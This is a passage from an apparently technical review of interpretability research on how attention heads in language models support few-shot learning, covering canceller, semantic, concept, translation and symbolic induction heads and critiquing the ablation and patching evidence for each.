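| Modular, 1B | 54.6% | 58.2% | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 |
| Modular, 1.4B | 56.2% | 59.8% | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 |

Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In the first row, removing the writers lowers the log-odds by 0.25, and removing the cancellers raises them by 0.29. Removing all 14 heads together hardly changes the log-odds, because the two groups' contributions partly cancel in the residual stream. A researcher who ran only the joint ablation would wrongly conclude that the heads do nothing.

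The cancellation is less complete under mean ablation, where removing both groups in the same setting lowers the log-odds by 0.17. The exact zero in the table is therefore partly due to the choice of ablation.

The accuracy gains are weaker evidence than they appear, because the models can barely do these tasks. If the numbers and rules are drawn uniformly, a model that always gave the label for "the rule is not met" would score about 61% on the hierarchical family and 71% on the modular one. None of the intact models does better. An ablation could therefore raise accuracy by making a model favour the more common label. The mean-ablation results fit this explanation. Removing the cancellers changed accuracy by −0.2 to +7.4 points, but removing the writers also raised accuracy on the modular rules, from 54.6% to 63.4% in the 1-billion-parameter model.

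The paired prompts give better evidence that cancellers exist. A constant preference for one label is the same under both rules, so it can't affect that measurement. It is less clear that cancellers reduce accuracy on tasks the models do well.

Whether a head cancels also depends on the task. Removing the 410-million-parameter model's hierarchical-rule cancellers on antonym prompts lowered the right answer's logit by 1.56 nats, so the group supports the right answer on that task. The cancellers also respond to the content of the prompt. Most of the answer-relevant content they write comes from the demonstrations and the query, though they attend less to the labels and more to the formatting than writers do.

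If some induction heads act as cancellers, Yin and Steinhardt's finding that induction heads matter no more than random ones could hide opposing effects. This is only a possibility, because the writer-canceller study didn't measure induction scores or its candidates' overlap with heads chosen by FV score. Ranking heads by the absolute size of their effect wouldn't solve the problem. The top 20 heads by that measure included 9 of the 14 cancellers and 1 of the 27 writers on the hierarchical rules, and 1 of the 13 cancellers and 16 of the 27 writers on the modular rules.

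### Does the trend continue in larger models?

The evidence that the gap between FV heads and induction heads grows with model size comes from models with at most 7 billion parameters, released between 2019 and 2023. Only the Pythia models share one design across most of that size range. The case for a trend depends entirely on the ablations, because the FV scores show no trend with size. They are highest in the Pythia models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters, and very low in both the smallest Pythia model and Llama 2.

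Greater redundancy in larger models could explain part of that trend. If larger models have more heads that can take over from removed induction heads, removing the strongest ones will reduce performance less as models grow, even if the models use induction as much as before. The small losses in the two larger GPT-2 models are consistent with this, although the range across models was wide.

Kapl and colleagues' results also show that size isn't the only influence on how much a model relies on induction heads. They compared a standard, a grown and a looped model, which had the same training data and reached the same effective depth in different ways. When they removed larger shares of induction heads but kept the top FV heads, few-shot performance fell more in the grown and looped models than in the standard one. FV heads still mattered more than induction heads in all three.

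## Semantic induction heads and fuzzy matching

The ablation studies by Yin and Steinhardt and by Crosbie and Shutova identify induction heads by how they attend to exact repeats of random tokens. That test can't detect a head that matches different words with similar meanings, so the ablations don't show how much such heads contribute to few-shot learning.

Induction can be inexact in what it matches or in what it outputs. Suppose a text contains "Mary has a dog" and later reaches "The girl has a". A head with a fuzzy match treats "girl" as similar to "Mary", attends to "dog" and promotes that word. If the text instead continues "Mary has a kind of", a head can match "Mary" exactly and attend to "dog", but it needs a fuzzy output because the right answer is the related word "animal". These examples are adapted from *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs*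 (Ni, Xiao and colleagues, 2025).

A fuzzy match alone can't solve the antonym prompt, because "slow" isn't in the prompt to copy. A head with a fuzzy output could attend to "fast" and promote "slow". But if its weights always turned words into their opposites, it would do this regardless of the demonstrations, so something else would have to determine when the model uses the head.

### Heads that translate and match categories

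Olsson and colleagues' 2022 hypothesis already allowed for both kinds of inexactness. They wrote it as [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], where A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B. They illustrated it with three heads from their 13-billion-parameter model, all of which also count as induction heads on repeated random tokens.

One head copies repeated text literally, and another helps with translation when the same sentence appears in English, French and German. The translation head attends to the earlier word whose translation comes next, even where the languages order their words differently. It doesn't always raise the logit of the translated word directly, and Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output further. Its copying score is 0.20, compared with 0.89 for the head that copies literally.

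The third head works on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the label depends on whether the line contains a month or a colour, and whether it contains an animal or a fruit. From each colon, the head puts about 65% of its attention on earlier labels of the right category. With four equally common categories, attention spread evenly over the labels would put about 25% there. This head combines a fuzzy match with an exact output, since the correct label is the same as the one it attends to.

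Olsson and colleagues call these examples anecdotal and rate this evidence as "plausibility" only. They chose the heads for their behaviour, and looked at where the heads attend and which logits they raise directly. They did not remove the heads to see whether translation or classification got worse.

Two explanations have been suggested for why one head might copy literally and also match loosely. The head may implement a general similarity match, of which exact copying is a special case. Or it may always do the same simple operation, and match loosely only because earlier layers give related words similar representations.

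*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) formalizes the similarity match as a rule that compares the current token's vector with each earlier token's vector by their dot product, then copies whatever followed the similar ones. A two-layer transformer with one head per layer and no feed-forward blocks can approximate this rule, with an efficiency that doesn't depend on text length. The result shows that a fuzzy match needs no more components than a literal one, but it doesn't show that trained models work this way. It also doesn't cover fuzzy outputs, because the rule copies the following token exactly.

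Crosbie and Shutova based their word-pair tasks on Olsson and colleagues' category example and added the ablations it lacked. They kept demonstrations like "mango monkey: Foo" out of prompts with the query "mango shark:", so the model couldn't rely on the repeated fruit. With five demonstrations, removing the top 3% of induction heads lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on one two-way task from 83.1% to 51.6%, close to chance, while removing random heads lowered it to 78.8%. InternLM2-20B depended less on these heads, and its accuracy with ten demonstrations fell only from 95.6% to 89.1%.

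Crosbie and Shutova also examined the Llama head with the highest score on random tokens. At the end of "grape", it attended to the tokens that had followed earlier fruits. This supports the claim that heads identified by literal matching also match categories. It doesn't settle where the matching happens, because removing a head has the same effect whether the head or earlier layers recognize that grapes and mangoes are fruit. Their attention-blocking experiment can't show how much the category pattern matters by itself, because it also blocked attention to the labels.

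### Semantic induction heads and the relation index

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, searched for heads with fuzzy outputs. They started from triplets that link two words in a text, such as (pen, Used-for, writing) or (pen, modifier, nice). A semantic induction head attends to the source word ("pen") and raises the logit of the related word ("writing" or "nice").

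They score each head with a relation index. For a given triplet, they consider every position after both words have appeared and do the following:

1. Check that the head attends to the source word more than to any other token, and more than 2.2 times as much as to the runner-up. If it doesn't, they skip the position.
2. Project the head's output onto the vocabulary, which gives a probability p_k for each token k that has appeared in the text so far. They subtract the mean of these probabilities and set negative results to zero: q_k = max(0, p_k − mean(p)).
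3. Divide the related word's value by the total: a = q_related / Σ_k q_k.

The relation index is the average of a over positions and triplets.

In a made-up example, the text is "a nice pen for writing a letter" and the model has reached the second "a". The head puts 60% of its attention on "pen" and at most 20% on any other token, so this position is included. Projecting the head's output gives probabilities of 0.10 for "writing", 0.06 for "nice", 0.02 for "pen" and 0.01 each for "a" and "for". The mean is 0.04, so q is 0.06 for "writing", 0.02 for "nice" and zero for the rest. The value of a is 0.06/0.08 = 0.75 for (pen, Used-for, writing) and 0.25 for (pen, modifier, nice).

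Ren and colleagues applied the index to InternLM2-1.8B, which has 384 heads, using 1,000 paragraphs annotated with relations between entities. They tested three grammatical dependencies (subject, object and modifier) and seven semantic relations, including Part-of, Used-for and Hyponym-of (a kind of). The highest-scoring heads reached almost 0.3 for subjects and objects, and slightly less for modifiers. As a baseline, they replaced the related word with the tenth token in the text, and every head scored below 0.1. About ten heads stood out for objects, and between 5 and 15 for each semantic relation. Some heads scored highly on several relations, or on the same relation in both directions.

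These results show that the outputs of some heads give more weight to related words than to an arbitrary word, but the index has several weaknesses. It compares the related word only with other words in the text, and it stays the same if all the probabilities are multiplied by the same factor. If the probabilities in the example were a thousand times smaller, "writing" would still score 0.75, although the head would hardly affect the prediction.

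The baseline is also weak. Related words tend to be close together, so a head that promotes whatever is near the source word could beat a baseline that uses the tenth token. An unrelated word at the same distance would be a better control. This matters most for semantic relations, because Ren and colleagues replaced each entity with a capital letter to avoid multi-token names. If "pen" becomes "P" and "writing" becomes "R", the model must infer from the rest of the sentence that P is used for R, and proximity is an obvious cue.

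The name "induction" is also loose here, because the index sets no condition on the current token. That token doesn't have to resemble anything before the source word, so a head that attended to "pen" from every later position would qualify.

### The reported link to in-context learning

Ren and colleagues divide in-context learning into three levels. The first, loss reduction, is a version of token-loss difference. The second, format compliance, means answering in the right form, for example with a digit. The third, pattern discovery, means giving the correct answer. They trained a 20-layer model from scratch and measured all three on checkpoints saved every 200 steps (about 0.8 billion tokens).

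Loss reduction began immediately, and format compliance began after about 400 steps. Pattern discovery appeared after 1,000 to 2,000 steps, first on tasks such as labelling "apple, January" as 0 and "April, orange" as 1, and later on judging whether two words have a given relation. The relation index of some heads began to rise around the same time as pattern discovery. Ren and colleagues infer from this that semantic induction heads play a crucial role in in-context learning.

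The timing is weak evidence for that inference. Other heads' relation indexes rose from the start of training, well before pattern discovery. The published curves for grammatical dependencies also show only a sample of heads whose index increased. More importantly, the answers to the labelling tasks are digits that already appear in the prompt. A head with a fuzzy match could find the right digit and copy it, whereas a head that promotes "writing" when it attends to "pen" has no obvious use on these tasks. The link is more plausible for the tasks about relations, but Ren and colleagues did not remove or patch any heads to test it.

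Ren and colleagues' method was also limited to relations between single tokens in English and to models with about 1 billion parameters. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) mention semantic induction heads as related work but test a different set of heads, selected for copying multi-token words. Removing those heads makes models worse at translating words and producing synonyms and antonyms. This shows that heads carrying meaning matter for such tasks, but it doesn't confirm the role that Ren and colleagues propose for semantic induction heads.

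### Relations stored in a head's weights

There is causal evidence for fuzzy outputs when the relation is general knowledge. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, look for them in the weights, without running the model. For each head they compute

M = E W_VO U

where E is the embedding matrix, W_VO combines the head's value and output matrices, and U is the unembedding matrix. The entry for "France" and "Paris" estimates how strongly the head promotes "Paris" when it attends to "France". A head's score for a relation is the share of word pairs in which the second word is among the first word's top entries (the top 25 for Llama 3.1 models and the top 10 for the others). A score of 15% or more counts as implementing the relation. Exact copying has the same form, with each word paired with itself.

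This method measures only what a head would write if it attended to a particular word. It doesn't account for where the head actually attends or how earlier layers have changed the word's representation. Elhelo and Geva therefore compared the scores with what heads wrote in prompts like "This is a document about France". In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation across heads was 0.86 for antonyms and 0.85 for capitals. For the last letter of a word, it was 0.67 when each head could attend only to the word itself and 0.36 when it could attend to the whole prompt, so some heads write something different in context.

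They also removed the highest-scoring heads for each relation, up to 150 in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, by setting their outputs to zero. The table shows the model's accuracy on prompts such as "The capital of France is" and on control tasks that need other relations.

| Relation | Intact | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed | Control tasks, intact | Control tasks, relation heads removed |
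|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89% | 90% |
| Country to language | 100% | 8% | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% | 92% | 63% |
| Object to category | 78% | 39% | 68% | 90% | 87% |

The effect is large and specific for countries. For comparatives, accuracy on the control tasks also fell, so some of the removed heads must be used for other tasks too. Accuracy often fell less in the Llama 3.1 models, but for 9 of 11 relations it still fell more than it did on the control tasks or after removing random heads.

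The experiment shows that models depend on heads with fuzzy outputs to recall facts, but its prompts name the relation and contain no demonstrations. It therefore doesn't show how a few examples would lead a model to use its capital heads rather than its language heads. It also doesn't test Ren and colleagues' results with letters, since fixed weights can't store what "P" is used for in one paragraph.

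### Relating heads and generalized induction heads

Ni and colleagues' benchmark, Generalized Associative Recall, varies the match and the output separately. Each problem lists a few facts, such as "John has an apple. Mary has a dog", and ends with a sentence to complete. The model has to find the relevant fact, then give either the item in it or something related to that item. Accuracy fell as more of these steps became inexact. When both were inexact and the sentence contained a negation, every model with reported results for this breakdown scored below 40%, including the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo.

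The models erred more often in matching the item than in producing the output. Ni and colleagues examined 100 wrong answers each from GPT-4 and Vicuna-33B (an open model with 33 billion parameters). In 79 of GPT-4's wrong answers and 88 of Vicuna's, the model had applied the right kind of relation to the wrong item, for example by answering "fruit" when the relevant item was an animal.

To find the heads involved, they used attribution patching on eight tasks that Vicuna-33B does well. Attribution patching estimates the effects of activation patching from gradients. They identified relating heads, which attend from one word to a related one, such as from "fruit" to "apple". They also found generalized induction heads, which attend to the word that goes with the related one. A generalized induction head at "girl" attends to "dog", because Mary is a girl and has the dog. The match is fuzzy,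 and unlike in literal induction, the attended word need not come immediately after the matched one.

The circuit Ni and colleagues propose could also explain how a demonstration selects a relation. Each prompt contains one solved example, and a relating head detects how the example's answer relates to its item, for instance that "animal" is the category of "dog". Other heads carry this signal to the end of the prompt, where it activates heads that attend to the new item and promote its category. The category-promoting heads have fuzzy outputs, and different relations use different heads. The signal's role is similar to a function vector's, although they don't compare their heads with function vector heads.

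The interventions test only parts of this circuit. Ni and colleagues' strong intervention forced heads to attend entirely to the correct word. Their weak intervention replaced a head's attention weights with those of the other head in the model that best fitted the expected pattern. Both raised accuracy, and strong intervention on all the selected heads brought Vicuna-33B close to the level of Llama-3-70B or above it. But forcing attention onto the right word gives the model part of the solution, so an improvement shows that correct attention by these heads helps, not that the model normally depends on it.

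The evidence for relating heads is even weaker, because Ni and colleagues intervened on them only together with induction heads, and only on yes-or-no versions of the tasks. They did not intervene on the path by which a demonstration selects a relation.

Ni and colleagues have better evidence for a more specialized group, which they call True and False heads. These heads combine information from relating heads to determine whether a statement fits the facts in the prompt. On 330 yes-or-no questions that Vicuna-33B had answered correctly, they activated the heads for the wrong answer and disabled those for the right one. This reversed 131 of the answers, lowering accuracy to 60%.

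## Concept induction heads and the two routes of copying

A token induction head copies one token at a time, which is of little use when a word and its translation split into different numbers of tokens. In an example from Feucht and colleagues, the French phrase for "potatoes" takes four tokens and the English word takes two ("pot" and "atoes"), so the pieces don't line up. They looked for heads that avoid this problem by attending to the end of a multi-token word and copying its meaning as a unit. They call these concept induction heads. (Concept vectors, despite the name, come from a different selection of heads.)

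According to the dual-route model, language models have both token induction heads and concept induction heads, which work in parallel. A model can copy "windowpane" token by token, or it can copy the word's meaning and then generate the word from that meaning.

The idea of two routes comes from the psychology of reading. On the dual-route account, a reader can recognize a familiar word as a whole and go straight to its meaning, or convert its letters into sounds. Only the second route works for unfamiliar words. Brain injuries can damage one route and spare the other. In 1966, the psychologists John Marshall and Freda Newcombe described a patient with deep dyslexia, who read CANARY as "parrot" and COLLEGE as "school". They later described the opposite condition, surface dyslexia, in which people have to sound words out before they can understand them.

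In the analogy, tokens correspond to letters. The analogy alone isn't evidence of how transformers work, but it implies that removing a model's token induction heads should cause mistakes that preserve meaning, while removing its concept induction heads should leave exact copying intact.

### Scoring a head by the second token

To find concept induction heads, Feucht and colleagues used activation patching on repeated text. For example, the word "waxwing" splits into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". The clean prompt consists of random tokens x₁ … x_n, "waxwing", a line break, the same random tokens again, and a single "w". The corrupted prompt has the same second half, but other random tokens replace everything before the line break, so there is no "waxwing" to copy.

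The researchers take one head's output at x′_n, the last random token before the final "w", and patch it from the clean run into the corrupted one. They then measure how much more probable "ax" becomes after the final "w".

At x′_n, the next token to predict is "w". A head that copies only the next token would write "w" there, which would hardly help predict "ax" because the corrupted prompt already contains the "w". If the patch does make "ax" more probable, the head must have written something about the rest of the word at x′_n, before the word's first token appeared. Later layers at "w" can then attend back to x′_n and use that information. The head was most likely copying information about the whole word.

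The concept copying score of head j in layer ℓ is the average of this effect over a set C of multi-token words:

ConceptCopying(ℓ, j) = (1/|C|) Σ_{c ∈ C} ( P(c₂ | p̃, a_{ℓj} := a_{ℓj}(p)) − P(c₂ | p̃) )

Here p is the clean prompt, p̃ is the corrupted prompt, and c₂ is the word's second token. The replacement, marked :=, happens only at x′_n. The set contained 1,024 names of people and things from a dataset of factual statements.

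The token copying score uses sequences r of random tokens in place of words, and it measures the first token instead of the second:

TokenCopying(ℓ, j) = (1/|R|) Σ_{r ∈ R} ( P(r₁ | p̃, a_{ℓj} := a_{ℓj}(p)) − P(r₁ | p̃) )

A head could get a high concept copying score without representing words if it copied the next few tokens as a list. Feucht and colleagues tested this by measuring how much each head promotes the second token of a random sequence. Some heads do promote it, but in all four models tested, the largest effect was at most a third of the largest effect for real names. Copying lists of tokens therefore explains only a small part of the result.

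The score is less informative about how specific the copied meaning is. A head that had written only "jazz musician" might also make "Chambers" more likely after "Paul", without having copied the bassist Paul Chambers's name.

The effects are also very small. The highest concept copying score in Llama-2-7b is 0.0011, a rise of about a tenth of a percentage point, and the second-highest score is about ten times smaller. Small effects are expected when the patch changes one head at one position and later layers have to retrieve the information from another position. But because the effects are so small, the score is useful mainly for ranking heads, and other experiments have to show whether the highest-ranked heads are important.

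The two rankings share few heads. Across all heads, the two scores are uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b and negatively correlated in Llama-2-7b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. The top concept heads are mostly in early-middle layers, while the top token heads are more scattered and more often late.

### Where the two kinds of head attend

If concept heads copy whole words, they should attend to the place where the model stores the whole word. Each position can draw only on earlier ones, so the last token of "windowpane" is the first position where the model can have combined all the pieces. Feucht and colleagues measured attention from x′_n to the last token c_m of a word that followed the same random tokens earlier:

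LastTokenMatching(ℓ, j) = (1/|C|) Σ_{c ∈ C} A_{ℓj}[x′_n, c_m]

For comparison, they computed each head's prefix-matching score on random sequences. In both scores, A is the attention weight multiplied by the length of the value vector at the attended position, then rescaled so the values sum to one. This discounts attention to tokens from which the head reads almost no information, such as the start-of-text marker.

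When Llama-2-7b is about to repeat "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attend to "window" and its concept heads attend to "ane". Across all heads in that model, the token copying score correlates with attention to the next token (0.63), and the concept copying score correlates with attention to the last token (0.44). Both correlations are also significant in the other three models. The copying scores are not computed from attention, so these correlations are separate evidence that the two rankings pick out different behaviour.

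Some heads don't fit neatly into either group. The third-highest-scoring token head in Llama-2-7b also attends to "ane", and some concept heads give the next token up to 20% of their attention. Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads may copy whatever comes next, whether that is a token or a word.

### Removing one kind of head at a time

The main test uses vocabulary lists. For example, a prompt gives ten numbered French words and then their English translations, stopping just before the tenth. Similar lists cover other languages, synonyms, antonyms, uppercase and title case. In two further tasks, the second list repeats the first. One uses English words and the other uses random tokens ("nonsense copying"). An answer is correct if its first token is correct. The translation, synonym and antonym tasks exclude pairs whose two words start with the same token.

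For each task, they ran 1,024 prompts and removed increasing numbers of heads from the top of one ranking or the other. They removed a head by replacing its output at every position with an average over ordinary text.

| Model (training tokens) | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b (2 trillion) | Nonsense copying fails, and the other tasks survive | Translation, synonyms and antonyms fall, while copying and capitalization survive |
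| Llama-3-8b (over 15 trillion) | Similar, though capitalization seems to use both kinds of head | Similar, with the same exception |
| OLMo-2-7b (4 trillion) | Similar | Similar, but nonsense copying also falls |
| Pythia-6.9b (0.3 trillion) | Translation, synonyms and antonyms fall too | Tasks that depend on meaning fall much more than the others |

The Llama-2-7b result is persuasive because each ablation spared the tasks that the other damaged. If concept heads were simply more important than token heads, or translation more fragile than copying, one kind of task would have suffered more in both ablations. The concept heads also had to generalize, because they were selected for making the second token of a name more likely, while the lists test the first token of ordinary words.

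The model can still copy English words when either set of heads is ablated alone, as expected if the two routes work in parallel and either is enough. Ablating both sets at once would test this directly, because English copying should then fail.

Pythia-6.9b fits the two-route account less well. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but they note that it was trained on little text and suggest that its two kinds of head may still be partly fused. The amount of training text can't be the only factor, because OLMo-2-7b saw twice as much as Llama-2-7b, yet its highest-ranked token and concept heads overlap more, and removing its concept heads makes it worse at copying nonsense.

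The separation also depends on word length. Feucht and colleagues repeated the Llama-2-7b ablations with 256 prompts per task, using words of one, two or three tokens. Removing the concept heads harmed translation less for single-token French words, but still harmed it more than it harmed exact copying. They infer that token heads may help with meaning when a word is a single token. This limits how far the result applies to typical few-shot prompts, because words like "hot" and "cold" are usually single tokens.

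On their project page, Feucht and colleagues suggest that the two routes help explain why Yin and Steinhardt found token induction heads less important than FV heads for few-shot learning. Token induction heads copy verbatim, which isn't enough for tasks like translation. The vocabulary lists support this explanation for answers that don't appear in the prompt.

### Paraphrasing instead of copying

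Feucht and colleagues also gave each model a sentence from Nabokov's *Pale Fire* twice and had it write the sentence a third time with the top 32 token heads ablated. Llama-2-7b wrote a recognizable paraphrase. "In many cases" became "many times", "not without pleasure" disappeared, and "a kind of opalescent light" moved to the end. The unablated model copied the sentence exactly.

Llama-3-8b did something similar with Python code. Given a loop that collects every second item of a list, the ablated model wrote an equivalent one-line list comprehension.

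These errors resemble deep dyslexia, but they are illustrative examples rather than measurements. Feucht and colleagues chose to remove 32 heads because this number produced paraphrases without stopping copying entirely. Of the four models, only Llama-3-8b rewrote the code correctly. Pythia-6.9b began agreeing with the comments mentioned in the sentence, and stayed close to the original only when the researchers removed 16 heads and gave it more of the sentence to start from. OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b reproduced none of the words in a list. Some of the paraphrasing could therefore come from the model continuing on the same topic after its copying is generally weakened, rather than from a second route that stayed intact.

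A later survey of what attention heads do, in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026), is consistent with the two routes, but it shows only a difference in behaviour, so it is weaker support than the ablations.

### Moving a word between translation prompts

If concept heads carry meaning and not spelling, their outputs should still be usable when the model is generating text in another language. Feucht and colleagues tested this with pairs of few-shot translation prompts, each with five demonstrations. In one pair, the first prompt was for translating "niño" (child) from Spanish to Italian, and the second was for translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The researchers took the outputs of the top concept heads at the last token of the first prompt and patched them into the second, repeating the patch for each token the model generated.

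The model then wrote 孩子, the Chinese for "child". The patch had changed which word the model translated, but not the language of the answer. In Llama-2-7b, patching worked best with about 80 of the 1,024 heads, roughly the number at which the ablations best separate translation from nonsense copying. The effect also appeared in Llama-3-8b and for two other combinations of languages, with varying strength.

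This shows that concept heads carry more than a vague category such as "a person", which would not be enough to produce the word for "child" reliably. It doesn't show that the representation is equally neutral between all languages. The representation could be closer to English than to Spanish, for instance, as long as later layers can turn it into Chinese.

Patching FV heads gave the opposite result. When Feucht and colleagues patched the outputs of Llama-2-7b's top FV heads from a French-English prompt into a German-Russian one, the model still translated the German word, but into English instead of Russian. So in this pair of prompts, concept heads determine which word the model writes and FV heads determine its language. For the antonym prompt, this suggests that FV heads specify "give the opposite" and concept heads bring the meaning of "fast" to the final arrow. Patching between translation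 prompts doesn't test this directly, but removing either kind of head does hurt the model's performance on antonyms in the vocabulary lists.

The result for FV heads is less general. Patching FV heads from the Spanish-Italian prompt into the Japanese-Chinese one did not make Llama-2-7b answer in Italian. One possible reason is that English is an easy language to switch to. A patch that only removed the signal for Russian might leave the model writing English by default.

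Another reason may be that the FV score tends to miss heads that encode only the output language, just as it misses heads that encode only the answer's category, because shuffling the labels changes neither the language nor the category.

In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem for whole-sentence translation by using two kinds of corrupted prompt. One hides the target language by using demonstrations that are correctly translated into a mixture of languages. The other hides that the task is translation by pairing each source sentence with an unrelated sentence in the target language. They patched average head outputs into both kinds of prompt, much as Todd and colleagues did, and tested translation between English and ten other languages.

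The two tests selected mostly different heads. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, 13% of the heads in either test's top 5% were in both (a Jaccard index of 0.13). Adding the average outputs of about 1% of heads from each group made the model translate about as well without instructions as with them. Adding only one group's outputs worked much less well.

When Lasnier and colleagues removed 1% of the language heads, the model could no longer keep to the target language when translating out of English, and mixed several languages in one sentence. Translations into English stayed in English, which supports the idea that English is the default. When they removed the other group, the model translated poorly and repeated the source sentence.

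These results make it more likely that some heads specify a particular output language, including languages other than English. They also show that a translation prompt has to specify more than the language. The second group encodes something like "preserve the meaning", and Lasnier and colleagues could reuse its vectors from one language pair in another with little loss, except in languages the model handles badly. But these heads carry only part of the task, because a vector averaged over many prompts can't contain the meaning of any one sentence. Concept heads carry that content.

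In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) kept the task the same and swapped the source sentence to find heads that carry content. They estimated each head's effect on the probability of the correct translation for all 56 ordered pairs of eight languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, the heads with the largest effects were mostly the same for every pair, and some were in the top 20 for all 56.

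Removing the ten heads that most favoured the right translation lowered translation quality about twice as much as removing random heads from the same layers. It also made the model worse at telling right from wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in a single language, though it harmed grammar judgements less. Brinton and colleagues conclude that translation reuses mechanisms from other tasks. They didn't compute concept copying scores, so it isn't known whether these heads are concept induction heads. If they are, the heads that carry content aren't specific to translation or to a pair of languages.

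### What it means for the routes to be independent

Concept heads and FV heads overlap, even though the patching experiments separate them neatly. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept copying score also has the highest FV score, by a large margin. The two scores also have a weak positive correlation in all four models, although a few outliers contribute much of it in the Llama models.

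The same head ranks first in both rankings in these models, so the concept intervention and the FV intervention would be identical if only one head were patched. The difference between changing the word and changing the language must therefore come from heads further down each ranking. Feucht and colleagues have separated the combined effects of two sets of heads, and the top head may contribute to both.

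"Independent" also means different things for different pairs of head types. The model can copy English words with either token heads or concept heads, so it can lose one set and still copy. Translation needs both concept heads and FV heads, because the answer must be the right word in the right language. Removing FV heads therefore damages translation, synonyms and antonyms much as removing concept heads does, so ablation alone couldn't distinguish their roles. Patching distinguishes them by showing which part of the answer each set changes.

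Even token and concept heads are independent only in their effects on these tasks, because many token heads are in later layers and receive a residual stream that already includes the concept heads' output. Nonsense copying survives in Llama-2-7b, which shows that token heads don't need that information to copy random tokens. In OLMo-2-7b, where nonsense copying suffers, token heads may depend on it, or some heads ranked as concept heads may do both jobs. Some of that model's concept heads do score as token heads earlier in training.

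### Arithmetic with word meanings

All these experiments look at what heads do while a model runs. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, instead used the weights of Llama-2-7b's concept heads to extract meanings from the residual stream. They added up the matrices that determine what each of the top 80 concept heads writes:

L = Σ_{(ℓ,j) ∈ C₈₀} W_O W_V

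Multiplying a residual-stream state by L, the "concept lens", approximates what these heads would write if they all attended to that state. Feucht and colleagues had already used this lens on the word "cardinals", and the decoded output related to sports, the Catholic Church or birds, depending on the prompt.

The follow-up applies the concept lens to analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing, the kind that made the 2013 word2vec embeddings well known. For each word, the researchers ran a short phrase like "She travelled to Athens" through the model and took the state at the last token. They multiplied each state by L, did the arithmetic, and counted the analogy as correct if the result was closer to the right word than to any other word in the task. Accuracy was 80% with the concept lens and 47% with the raw states. On capital cities, the arithmetic did about as well as the model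 itself with five demonstrations.

A "token lens" made from the top 80 token heads worked better where the spelling changes, as in coding − code + dance = dancing. Plural nouns worked with either lens, but verb forms like "searches" worked only with the token lens. This difference is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on any patch or ablation. The two sets of weights extract different information from the same state, matching the difference in the vocabulary lists. For adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, however, neither lens beat the sum of the matrices for all heads in the model.

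The title of the follow-up calls these "subspaces", which is only loosely true. One head's matrix has rank at most 128, so it discards most of the state's 4,096 dimensions, but the sum over 80 heads has full rank and discards none completely. Accuracy was about the same when the researchers kept only the 256 strongest directions of L. A few hundred directions are therefore enough for these analogies, but restricting the lens to them doesn't improve the results, which it might have done if the others were only noise.

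The lens also fails on opposites such as "possible" and "impossible", as expected from Todd and colleagues' argument that no fixed offset turns words into their antonyms. A concept head may copy the meaning of "fast" to the end of the prompt, but turning that into "slow" takes more than adding a vector in this space.

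## Symbolic induction heads and abstract rules

A few-shot prompt can follow a rule that has nothing to do with particular tokens or their meanings. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used prompts like this one:

> iac ^ ilege ^ iac
>
> ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
>
> ks ^ ixe ^

The answer is "ks" because the third item in each example repeats the first. This rule is called ABA. Under the other rule, ABB, the third item repeats the second, so the answer would be "ixe". In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues used rules of this kind with seven-month-old infants to argue that human cognition includes symbol processing.

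A token induction head fails here as it does on the antonym prompt. At the final "^", it would promote the tokens that followed "^" earlier ("ilege", "iac", "yi", "ptest" and "ixe"), but not "ks". Heads that carry word meanings don't help either, because the tokens are random and the examples share only their pattern of repetition.

### From tokens to roles and back

Yang and colleagues propose that models solve these prompts in three stages:

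1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, act at the third item of each example. At the second "iac", such a head finds the same token earlier in the line and copies its position, not its identity. The result is a role, something like "same as the first item". The second "ptest" gets the same role, although the token is different.
2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, act at the final "^". They attend to the third items of the earlier examples, collect their role, and write a prediction that the next item will have that role too.
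3. **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, also act at the final "^". They use the predicted role to find the matching item in the unfinished line, "ks", and copy it.

Other researchers use "retrieval head" for heads that fetch information from far back in a long document. They identify those heads with different tests, so the two kinds of head may not be the same.

The last stage works only if the model has already linked "ks" to its role. Yang and colleagues assume the model does this by adding a vector for the role to the residual stream at "ks", as earlier work found for links between entities and their attributes.

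### Telling a role from a token

To find heads that carry roles, Yang and colleagues built pairs of prompts with the same third items and the same answer but different rules.

| Rule | First example | Second example | Unfinished line | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | iac, ilege, iac | ptest, yi, ptest | ks, ixe | ks |
| ABB | ilege, iac, iac | yi, ptest, ptest | ixe, ks | ks |

The experiment patched one head's output from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If the head carries only the token "ks", the model's answer should not change. If it carries the rule "repeat the second item", the model should complete the ABA prompt's unfinished line with "ixe", which is not the answer to either prompt.

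To find heads that carry tokens, they kept the rule the same and swapped the last two items, so that the answer changed but the role didn't. In both cases a head's score is

s = D(patched) − D(original), where D = logit("ixe") − logit("ks")

Patching the first kind of pair at the third items identified the symbol abstraction heads, and patching it at the final "^" identified the symbolic induction heads. Patching the second kind of pair at the final "^" identified the retrieval heads.

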